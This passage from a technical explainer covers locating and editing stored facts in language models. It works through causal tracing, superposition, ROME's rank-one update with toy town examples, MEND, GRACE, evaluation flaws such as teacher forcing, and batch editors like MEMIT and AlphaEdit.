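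On average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as tracing indicated, but tracing failed to identify which layer to edit for a given fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a strong addition in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If so, knowing where the old fact is stored gives little guidance on where to put the new one. The explanation is not settled, because it seems to require that middle layers be interchangeable, and the evidence on that conflicts. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite one that it does great damage.

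The result of tracing can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In Benz and colleagues' examples with GPT-2 XL, tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. They also used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, no token connected with South Africa was among the model's ten most likely continuations until layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. The edited model gives the requested answer but seems to arrive at it by a different process. Benz and colleagues chose these cases to demonstrate a tool, so the cases do not show how common such differences are.

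### Affecting an answer, storing a fact and changing it

The debate becomes clearer if one keeps apart three claims about a part of a model: that it affects an answer, that it stores the fact, and that changing it changes the answer. They come apart even in a program of two lines:

```
mayor = "Lena Ortiz"
print(mayor)
```

Deleting the `print` line removes the answer, although the line above still contains the name. Inserting `mayor = "Omar Reyes"` between the two lines makes the program print the new name, although the first line still contains the old one. So a line can affect the answer without storing the fact, and an edit can change the answer without changing the line that stores the fact.

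Experiments on knowledge neurons and causal tracing provide evidence that certain parts of a model affect its answer, and ROME's success shows that changing a certain matrix changes the answer. To establish that a set of weights stores a fact, researchers would also need to show that removing those weights removes the fact under every wording and leaves other facts intact, and that no other weights can supply it. None of these experiments shows this for even one fact. This matters in practice because, if an edit overrides an old fact without replacing it, the model may still give the old answer to questions that retrieve it in a different way.

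### Shared dimensions and self-repair

A fact may lack a clean location for a geometric reason. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers each and had to distinguish three towns. The model could give each town its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Town | Vector | Match with Northtown's vector |
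|---|---|---|
| Northtown | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Southtown | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| Westtown | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 |

When the text is about Northtown, Northtown's match is 1 and the other two towns' matches are negative. A function that sets negative numbers to zero leaves only Northtown, so three towns fit into two dimensions. This works when the text mentions one town at a time. If it mentions Northtown and Southtown together, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each town matches at only half strength. If it mentions all three towns, their vectors cancel out.

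Suppose the model computes the score for "Omar" by multiplying the town's vector by a pair of weights. An editor who wants "Omar" to score higher for Northtown can add (1, 0) to those weights. This raises the score by 1 for Northtown but lowers it by 0.5 for Southtown and Westtown. Any other edit to the weights would also change the score for at least one of those two towns, because an edit that affected neither would have to be at right angles to both of their vectors, which is impossible in a plane. If there were only two towns, with vectors at right angles to each other, the editor could change the score for either one separately.

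Real models have far more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, so an edit of strength 1 would shift an unrelated feature by around 0.016. That is small, but the edit shifts many features at once. Geva and colleagues counted 3.6 patterns per key, as expected if features share neurons, though this does not prove that they do.

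Self-repair makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove part of a model. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer changed its contribution, which made up for some of the loss. If switching off a neuron barely alters the answer, the neuron may be unimportant, or other parts may have compensated for it. Self-repair also makes facts harder to delete, since the model may still produce the answer after someone removes the part that normally supplies it.

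### Features and sparse weights

If single neurons mix several features, better units might be easier to locate. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first matrix computes a strength for each feature, and the function ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The second matrix adds a direction for every feature that remains. Training favors an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ of the activations and penalizes the use of many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as accounting.

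*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with the ordinary neurons in MLP layers and finds little difference. In one test, simple classifiers used one or the other to detect properties of a text, such as its sentiment. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers were right 87.9 percent of the time with autoencoder features and 87.6 percent with neurons. They reached 83.7 percent with an untrained transformer whose weights were random, so most of the score is weak evidence of what the model learned in training. The autoencoder also reproduced only 59 percent of the variation in Llama's activations, so its features leave out the rest.

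In another test, closer to editing, they checked whether changing features could alter one attribute of a country, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. For one model, changes to autoencoder features left the other attributes alone 98.5 percent of the time, but altered the intended attribute in only 0.2 percent of cases. Side effects were rare because the changes almost never had any effect. Ye and colleagues also studied transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a whole MLP layer, and found that most of their features had no close counterpart among the layer's own neurons. Someone editing a model may therefore find the right feature but no matching place in the weights.

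Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, instead trained models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a simple task, they could then remove the parts of the model that the task did not need and study the small circuit that remained. Its neurons often corresponded to recognizable concepts, and a person could follow the connections between them. Such a circuit is closer to readable source code than anything researchers have extracted from an ordinary model. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many. The circuits also perform small hand-made tasks and do not store facts about the world.

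### Swapping the elements of a problem

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how a model represents the parts of a problem it is working on. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a vector is a sum of pairs, each of which ties an element to its position. "Cats chase dogs" would have the pairs cats–subject, chase–verb and dogs–object. If $f_i$ is the vector for an element and $r_i$ the vector for its position, the whole sentence becomes

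$$E = W \left( \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i \right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the size the model uses. DISCOVER learns all these quantities from the model's activations. Because the pairs form a sum, a researcher can subtract one pair and add another.

McCoy and colleagues edited the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Given "-2 + 3 * -4", the model answers −14. They replaced the 3 with an 8 in the activations and left the text unchanged. If the edit worked, the model would answer −34. Changes of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. They also moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of change in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model behaved as intended in 90.3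 percent of cases on average.

In these experiments, researchers can find and change a single item, but the items are elements of the current prompt, and the change lasts only for that prompt. The method does not locate the weights that produce the model's answer when it is asked for the capital of Ireland. It also identifies each item by a formula rather than a separate location, since each swap changes every number in a vector. The researchers applied the swaps to many tokens across the layers. When they limited a swap to the token in question, replacing one element with another worked almost as well, but moving an element to a new position succeeded much less often. They also had to specify the possible positions in advance, which is easier for a sum or a short sentence than for an open question.

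### A fact as a region

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) examines stored facts in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model. Such a model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary model uses only the words that come before. Guo and colleagues adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B by hiding the fact's subject instead of adding noise to it. They scaled the indirect effect so that 1 means full recovery of the answer.

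The first attention layer and the MLP parts of the next eight layers together recovered 0.943. The attention layer alone recovered 0.238, and the eight MLPs alone recovered 0.781. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. In this model, the fact can be traced to a block of layers but not to any single layer within it.

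Guo and colleagues also examined what the MLPs use as a key, and found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. When they let the subject's tokens draw only on the words for the relation, 84 percent of that layer's effect remained. "The mayor of Northtown is" and "Who runs the town hall in Northtown?" would therefore produce different keys for the same fact, and a question that starts from Omar Reyes would produce another key at his name. Guo and colleagues describe the fact as occupying a region of possible keys, so an edit fitted to one sentence covers only one point in that region.

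They used this to build a better edit. They made many partly hidden versions of one sentence, including reversed ones, and fitted the edit to all of them. The share of reversed questions answered correctly rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B. Published editors for ordinary models gained less than three points. Localization helped here, mainly by showing what the key is made of. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary language models, because the subject's position in them cannot receive information from the words that follow it. These models first gather information about Northtown and select the mayor only at the end of the prompt.

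## Writing one fact into the weights

An editor can change a model's answer without knowing where the model stores the old one. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one matrix in the network as a table of keys and values and writes a new entry into it. It computes the edit with a single formula, so researchers can also calculate how the edit will affect other subjects.

### Choosing a layer, a key and a value

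The matrix, $W$, is the second one in an MLP layer. The middle stage of the layer produces a key $k$, and the matrix turns this into a value $Wk$, which the layer adds to the running sum. To make Omar Reyes the mayor of Northtown, ROME needs a key that stands for Northtown and a value that leads the model to answer "Omar Reyes". Meng and colleagues go through four steps:

1. They choose a layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48, they edit layer 18, where causal tracing found the center of the MLP effect.
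2. They compute the key $k_*$. A program runs the model on text that ends in "Northtown" and reads the activations in the middle of the MLP at the last token of the name. The activations also depend on the words before the name, so the program tries 20 random openings of five or ten tokens and takes the average.
3. They search for the value $v_*$. The program leaves the weights alone, replaces the layer's output at "Northtown" with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent for up to 20 steps.
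4. They change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$.

The search for the value minimizes a penalty with two parts, which the program averages over the random openings:

$$-\log P_z(\text{Omar Reyes} \mid \text{The mayor of Northtown is}) + \text{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{Northtown is a}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{Northtown is a})\big)$$

$P$ stands for the original model's probabilities and $P_z$ for those with the trial vector in place. The first part falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second part is a KL divergence that measures how far the predictions after "Northtown is a" have moved from the original ones, and it is zero if they are the same. This part is meant to keep the model treating Northtown as a town.

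An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Northtown" does not depend on later words. "Northtown's mayor is" and "Northtown lies on the river" therefore produce the same key, and the edited layer returns the new value for both. That value must carry everything the layer contributes about Northtown, including its location on the river. The penalty covers only one other sentence about the town, so the procedure does not directly preserve the fact about the river.

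### Solving for the smallest change

Many different matrices would turn $k_*$ into $v_*$. ROME picks the one that changes the layer's output for ordinary text the least. Let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ be keys from ordinary text and let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix. The problem is then

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\Delta k_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)\,k_* = v_*$$

The sum depends on the ordinary keys only through the matrix $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, which records how often each direction occurs in the keys and which directions occur together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

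The standard method for a minimum with a side condition introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$, the Lagrange multipliers. At the minimum,

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the side condition gives $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*) = v_* - Wk_*$. The expression in parentheses is a single number, so one can divide by it. The new matrix is

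$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $W$, $\hat{W}$ | The MLP's second matrix before and after the edit |
| $k_*$ | The key for the edited subject, Northtown |
| $v_*$ | The value that leads to the new answer, Omar Reyes |
| $v_* - Wk_*$ | The difference between the new value and the old one |
| $C$ | The uncentered covariance of keys from ordinary text |
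| $k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$ | A number that scales the change so that $\hat{W}k_*$ is exactly $v_*$ |

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. It can alter all 67 million weights in a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, although 20,480 numbers are enough to describe it. Computing the whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL.

### How much of the change reaches another subject

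The formula also gives the effect on any other key $k'$. The edit moves that key's value in the same direction as Northtown's, by a share of

$$\text{leak} = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Suppose each key had only two numbers, with $k_* = (1, 0)$ for Northtown and $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$ for Southtown. If text uses all directions equally, $C$ is the identity matrix $I$ and drops out of the formula. The leak is then $0.6 / 1$, so 60 percent of the change made for Northtown also reaches Southtown.

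Now suppose that Southtown's key is common in ordinary text, so that $C = I + 9k'k'^\top$. The inverse is $C^{-1} = I - 0.9\,k'k'^\top$, which gives

$$C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0) - 0.9 \times 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.676, -0.432)$$

$$\text{leak} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.676 - 0.8 \times 0.432}{0.676} = \frac{0.06}{0.676} \approx 0.09$$

Only about 9 percent of the change now reaches Southtown. But a third town, Westtown, with the key (0, 1), comes off worse:

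| Town | Key | Share of the change if $C = I$ | Share if $C = I + 9k'k'^\top$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Southtown | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 9% |
| Westtown | (0, 1) | 0% | −64% |

To protect Southtown's value, the formula shifts the change toward the direction at right angles to Southtown's key. Westtown's key lies partly along that direction, so Westtown's value, which did not move before, now moves the opposite way from Northtown's. The formula protects Westtown's value only a little because Westtown adds little to the average over ordinary text.

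Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room to edit one subject without affecting others. But the covariance still protects those other subjects only on average and in proportion to how often their keys occur. A programming language guarantees that assigning a new value to one variable leaves every other variable unchanged. ROME gives no such guarantee for any particular subject, so whether an edit changes one fact alone is a matter of degree.

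Some leakage is useful. Different words before "Northtown" produce a slightly different key, say (0.96, 0.28), and the edit should reach that key too. That key receives 96 percent of the change in the first case and 78 percent in the second. The formula uses only the directions of the keys, so it cannot distinguish a new wording about Northtown from a question about a similar town. The same arithmetic therefore produces both generalization and unwanted side effects.

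A separate problem arises when the denominator is far too small, because the change then becomes enormous. Benz and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 XL to place China on the continent of Antarctica. The model collapsed after this single edit, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The denominator and the size of the change were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Earlier work had linked such collapses to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. The original program handled keys inconsistently, and a corrected version, R-ROME, brought the figures for this edit back to normal.

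### ROME's results in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that they compiled. False facts make a harder test than true ones because the model initially assigns them a low probability. One edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The researchers then give the edited model rephrased prompts about the university's location, and prompts about organizations that really are in Ankara, such as Agricultural Bank. The model passes on the university if it gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, and it passes on the other organizations if Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow.

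The table shows the pass rates for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning continues training the model on the new fact, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
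| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on both rephrasings and neighbors. On the larger GPT-J, it succeeded on 99.1 percent of rephrasings, but the score for neighbors fell from 83.0 to 78.9 percent.

To pass the test, the model only had to give Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, so it could pass while ranking a third city above both. The neighbors were other subjects with the same original answer, so they did not show whether the edit had damaged other facts about the university. Text generated by the edited models suggests that such damage can happen. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The result was more coherent after an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, when the model described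 Loch Lomond as part of the island's surroundings.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain a model. They also noted that it writes a fact in one direction only, so a model edited to name Omar Reyes as Northtown's mayor needs a second edit to name Northtown as the town where Reyes is mayor.

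### MEND, a network that learns to edit

A different approach is to train a second network to produce the change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use for a single correction. Applying this gradient directly tends to change the model too little or too much, so the paper's method, MEND, first passes it through small editor networks that improve it.

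The difficulty is size. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers has a gradient with 100 million entries, and even a simple linear map from that gradient to a rank-one edit would need about two trillion weights. But for each token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$. Here $u$ is the input to the matrix, and $\delta$ measures how the penalty responds to the matrix's output. MEND therefore takes only these two vectors, 20,000 numbers in all, and returns two adjusted vectors $\tilde{\delta}$ and $\tilde{u}$. With $\alpha$ as a learned step size, the edited matrix is

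$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^\top$$

Before anyone can use MEND, the editor networks have to practice on many sample edits. Their training penalty, with a constant $c$ that balances the two parts, is

$$c \cdot \big(-\log p_{\text{after}}(y' \mid x')\big) + \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first part rewards the right answer $y'$ to a rephrased question $x'$, and the second penalizes any change in the answer to an unrelated question $x_{\text{loc}}$. The training goals therefore include generalization and locality, two of the standard measures. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than 10 billion weights, and each edit afterwards is very fast. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J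 in 98 seconds, while ROME needed more than 12 hours.

MEND's performance depends on its training data. In tests by Meng and colleagues, a version trained on Wikipedia text succeeded with 75.9 percent of edits from a set of factual questions, while a version trained on questions from the same set reached 99.4 percent. After training on CounterFact, MEND succeeded on 97.0 percent of rephrasings, but the edited model still ranked the old answer above the new one for only 5.5 percent of neighboring subjects. For example, an edit that changed the location of Gazi University would very likely have changed the location of Agricultural Bank too. One likely reason is that the unrelated questions in MEND's training are picked at random and seldom concern a close neighbor, so the editor networks get little training in leaving neighbors unchanged.

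### GRACE, a table of corrections inside the network

GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small lookup table to one layer. As Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, describe it, each entry has three parts. The key $k_i$ is the vector that entered the layer when the model made its mistake. The value $v_i$ is a vector that leads to the right answer, which the method finds by gradient descent. The radius $\epsilon_i$ sets how close a new input has to be. For an incoming vector $h$ whose nearest key is $k_i$, the layer produces

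$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. In a model that generates text, the method compares and replaces only the vector at the last token of the prompt. If a new correction falls close to an existing entry and has the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answer is different, it adds an entry and gives each of the two a radius of half the distance between them.

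The leak in ROME fades gradually as keys become less alike, whereas GRACE applies a correction fully inside the radius and not at all outside it. The model therefore processes an input outside every radius exactly as before. Ripple-down rules in expert systems offer a comparable guarantee by confining each correction to the cases that reach it. The table also keeps corrections separate from the weights, so an editor can delete an entry, although this removes every correction the entry covers. An entry consists of activations, so people can't read it as they would a written rule.

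The choice of radius matters because a large one covers more wordings of the question but also covers unrelated questions. In the original tests, Hartvigsen and colleagues used 137 entries to correct 1,000 answers of a small question-answering model. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, the model then scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

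Later tests on larger models found that the entries mostly failed when the wording of a question changed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited three models with seven or eight billion weights. Under the usual scoring, GRACE scored at least 98 percent on the questions used for the edits, but only 37 to 42 percent on rephrasings. Under stricter scoring, it scored 8 to 10 percent on rephrasings. Placing a task instruction before the edited question lowered GRACE's score on one model from 99.8 to 41.2 percent. However, GRACE left every unrelated answer in the test unchanged, even after 1,000 edits. With the radius used in these tests, the correction about Northtown's mayor would not affect unrelated answers, but most people who asked about the mayor would not get the corrected answer.

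### Tests that supplied part of the answer

Most early papers on editing reported success rates close to 100 percent. One reason was a testing shortcut called teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. The test program appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct tokens before it.

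Suppose an edited model would still begin its answer with "Lena". Under teacher forcing, this first token counts as wrong, but the model then receives "The mayor of Northtown is Omar" and predicts the next token. If it predicts "Reyes", it scores 50 percent, although a user would have read "Lena Ortiz". The gap between this score and the share of fully correct answers grows with the length of the answer. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones are correct scores 90 percent under teacher forcing. If its errors are independent, it gets a whole four-token answer right only 66 percent of the time.

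Teacher forcing also hides what the model would write after the answer. The program checks exactly as many tokens as the correct answer has, so the result does not depend on whether the model would have stopped there.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these conveniences. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote the rephrasings. The researchers then edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly, of which there were 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat. Each edit started from the unedited model, so edits could not interfere with one another.

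With the usual scoring, the six methods tested averaged about 96 percent across the three models. When the model had to answer as it would for a user, the average was 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat. In the same test, FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1 percent and ROME 58.5 percent, while MEND reached 33.3 percent and GRACE 1.2 percent. The average understates how well the better methods did, but even those failed on about two questions in five.

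Harder questions explain little of this drop. On CounterFact, one of the older test sets, the average across models fell from 96.5 to 55.7 percent when Yang and colleagues changed only the way of testing. They then looked at the differences between the two tests one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and the model Llama-3-8b. Their separate comparisons can be put in a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

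| Test conditions | ROME | FT-M | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual editing test | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| A task instruction comes before the question. | 93.0% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own tokens. | 85.1% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| Another language model judges the answer as right or wrong. | 78.3% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| The model's own output determines where the answer ends. | 55.6% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

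ROME's score fell by about eight points when the model was no longer given the correct earlier tokens, and by nearly 23 when its answer was no longer cut to the right length. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, but in this order the length cutoff had the larger effect. It had hidden whatever the model generated after the answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then repeated his name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

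In the Röntgen case, the repeated name is still the right name, and a simple stopping rule could fix the answer. Some of the loss may therefore come more from the model's failure to stop than from the edit. That explanation does not cover the answer about April, where the text after the target contradicts it. Someone who maintains a model also cannot cut each answer to the right length without knowing the answer in advance.

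Yang and colleagues tested only some methods, on models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures are not an upper limit. In 2026, Guo and colleagues used QAEdit to test their editing method for diffusion language models. The method made 32.5 percent of previously wrong answers at least partly correct in LLaDA-8B and 44.6 percent in Dream-7B. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the earlier study because the models and scoring differ, but getting reliable answers to natural questions remained difficult.

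### Facts longer than a triple

All of these edits insert a short answer. A statute, a proof or a function in a program is much longer, and an editor that relies on a single vector at one token has to make the model produce the entire text from that vector. Such editors often fail, and the model's output breaks down.

AnyEdit, a method from 2025, gets around the limit by cutting the text into pieces of equal length. For each piece, it searches for a vector at the preceding token that makes the model produce that piece, given the earlier ones. It then solves for one change to the weights that stores all the key-value pairs together.

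Equal lengths can put the cuts in bad places. In one example, a cut divides the statement that 6 is the product of 2 and 3 just before the 2. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, instead cut where the text surprises the model most. They compute the surprisal of each token,

$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

which is high when the model gave the actual token $y_t$ a low probability after the preceding text $y_{<t}$. The method makes about one piece for every 40 tokens and starts the pieces at the highest peaks, which often coincide with the start of a new sentence or step.

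Where the text is cut matters because writing one piece can leak into another, as happens between towns. Tian and colleagues show that the interference between two pieces depends on $|k_t^\top A k_j|$, where $k_t$ and $k_j$ are their keys and $A$ is an inverse matrix built from $C$ and the new keys. If two pieces have similar keys, writing one disturbs the other. On their test texts, cutting at surprising tokens reduced the average similarity between pieces from 0.594 to 0.509, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

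They tested the method on texts from mathematics, programming, three sciences, news and poetry. The BLEU scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the word sequences in the model's answer match those in the target text. MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, is the method with no cuts.

| Model | MEMIT | AnyEdit | AnyEdit++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.6 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
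| Llama-3.1 8B | 42.6 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 58.5 | 81.8 | 85.3 |

Dividing the text brings most of the improvement, and placing the cuts well adds a few points more. The largest gain from better placement was on program code with Llama-2, where the score rose from 50.8 to 70.5.

Tian and colleagues also applied their cuts to FT-UKE, an editing method based on fine-tuning. It had already scored 99.9 on Llama-3.1 without them, so they could add almost nothing. Continued training thus did much better than solving for the weights at getting a model to reproduce a long text, although it offers no formula for the side effects. BLEU only measures how closely the model's words match the target text, so a model that had memorized a proof word for word would score 100 even if it could not apply the proof to a new problem.

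## What happens after many edits

Most of the tests described so far undid each edit before making the next one. If a city administration kept its facts in a language model, each edit would change weights that already contain the earlier ones, and even small unintended changes could add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated feature by 0.016 of the edit's strength, as in the earlier estimate for 4,096 dimensions. After 1,000 edits, the feature would have moved by about half the strength of one edit if the shifts went up and down at random, or by 16 times the strength of one edit if they all went the same way.

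### MEMIT: one solution for many facts

ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, gives up that exactness and looks for the best compromise between many new facts and a large sample of ordinary text. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, state the problem in a form that covers many related methods:

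$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\Delta k_i - r_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{u} \sum_{j=1}^{u} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum covers the $n$ new facts. Each has a key $k_i$ and a residual $r_i$, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The second sum covers $u$ keys from ordinary text, whose values should stay where they are. The constant $\lambda$, often 15,000, sets how much they count. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

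$$\Delta = R K^\top (K K^\top + C_0)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \frac{\lambda}{u} \sum_j k_j k_j^\top$$

Here the columns of $K$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the residuals.

Solving for both facts together reduces the interference between them, as the two towns from the earlier example show. Northtown's key is (1, 0) and Southtown's is (0.6, 0.8). If an editor uses ROME on one and then on the other, and ordinary text uses all directions equally, 60 percent of the change made for Southtown also reaches Northtown. With MEMIT and $C_0 = 0.25\,I$, each town receives only 74 percent of its own change, but it also receives only 12 percent of the other's.

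MEMIT also spreads the change across several neighboring MLP layers, so no single matrix has to change very much. It finds the target vector at the highest of these layers, then updates them in order from lowest to highest. With five layers, the lowest supplies a fifth of the difference between the current vector and the target, the next supplies a quarter of what remains, and so on, until the highest supplies the rest.

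However, the joint solution covers only the facts in one batch. When the editor adds another hundred facts a week later, MEMIT starts from the changed weights and no longer includes the earlier facts in the sum.

### AlphaEdit: keeping a sample of keys fixed

In MEMIT, ordinary keys only add a penalty, which a strong enough new fact can outweigh. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, aims for strict protection. It collects a sample of keys to preserve as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and computes a projection $P$ that removes every direction those keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Every update passes through $P$ before it reaches the weights:

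$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer therefore gives the same output as before for every key in the sample, however large $\Delta$ is. For later batches, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the layer's output for the keys of earlier edits.

Suppose the sample contains only Southtown's key, (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves one free direction, (0.8, −0.6), and an edit for Northtown has to use it. The edit does not change Southtown's value. But Westtown's key, (0, 1), is not in the sample, and its value changes by 75 percent as much as Northtown's, in the opposite direction. If the editor also adds Westtown's key to the sample, the two protected keys span the plane, $P$ becomes zero, and no edit is possible.

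The same conflict arises in real models, where a large sample of keys uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so a strict projection would leave no room for new facts. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the sample barely uses as unused, which makes $PK_0$ small but not exactly zero. The protection is approximate for that reason, and also because it covers only a sample of keys. A question about some other town may produce a key that the sample does not represent.

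### Weak directions in a layer's output

Ren and colleagues give a geometric argument for why repeated edits might do damage even when each one is small. Every update in this family is a sum of terms of the form $r v^\top$. When a key $k$ enters the layer, each term adds $(v \cdot k)\,r$ to the output, so $v$ determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input and $r$ determines which way the output moves. The argument concerns the output directions $r$, whereas AlphaEdit restricts only $v$. An edit that AlphaEdit has projected can therefore still push the output for an unprotected key in any direction.

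They recorded a layer's outputs for 100,000 inputs and computed the principal directions $u_k$, along which the outputs vary independently of one another. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and with $n$ inputs the output typically varies by $\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}$ along it. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

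When $n = 10{,}000$, the output typically varies by 5 along a strong direction with singular value 500 and by 0.005 along a weak one with singular value 0.5. A shift of 0.05 is 1 percent of the usual variation along the strong direction ($R_k = 0.01$) and ten times the usual variation along the weak one ($R_k = 10$).

The contrast is far greater in real models. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. Ren and colleagues call this pattern dimensional collapse, which is a rather strong term for most of the model. In the layers they measured between 5 and 25, the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the outputs use, is 76 to 80 percent of the maximum. It falls to 50 percent in layer 30 and 25 percent in layer 31.

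Only part of the argument is a proof:

| Step | Status | Support and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs hardly vary in some directions. | Assumed | Measurements on four models agree with it. |
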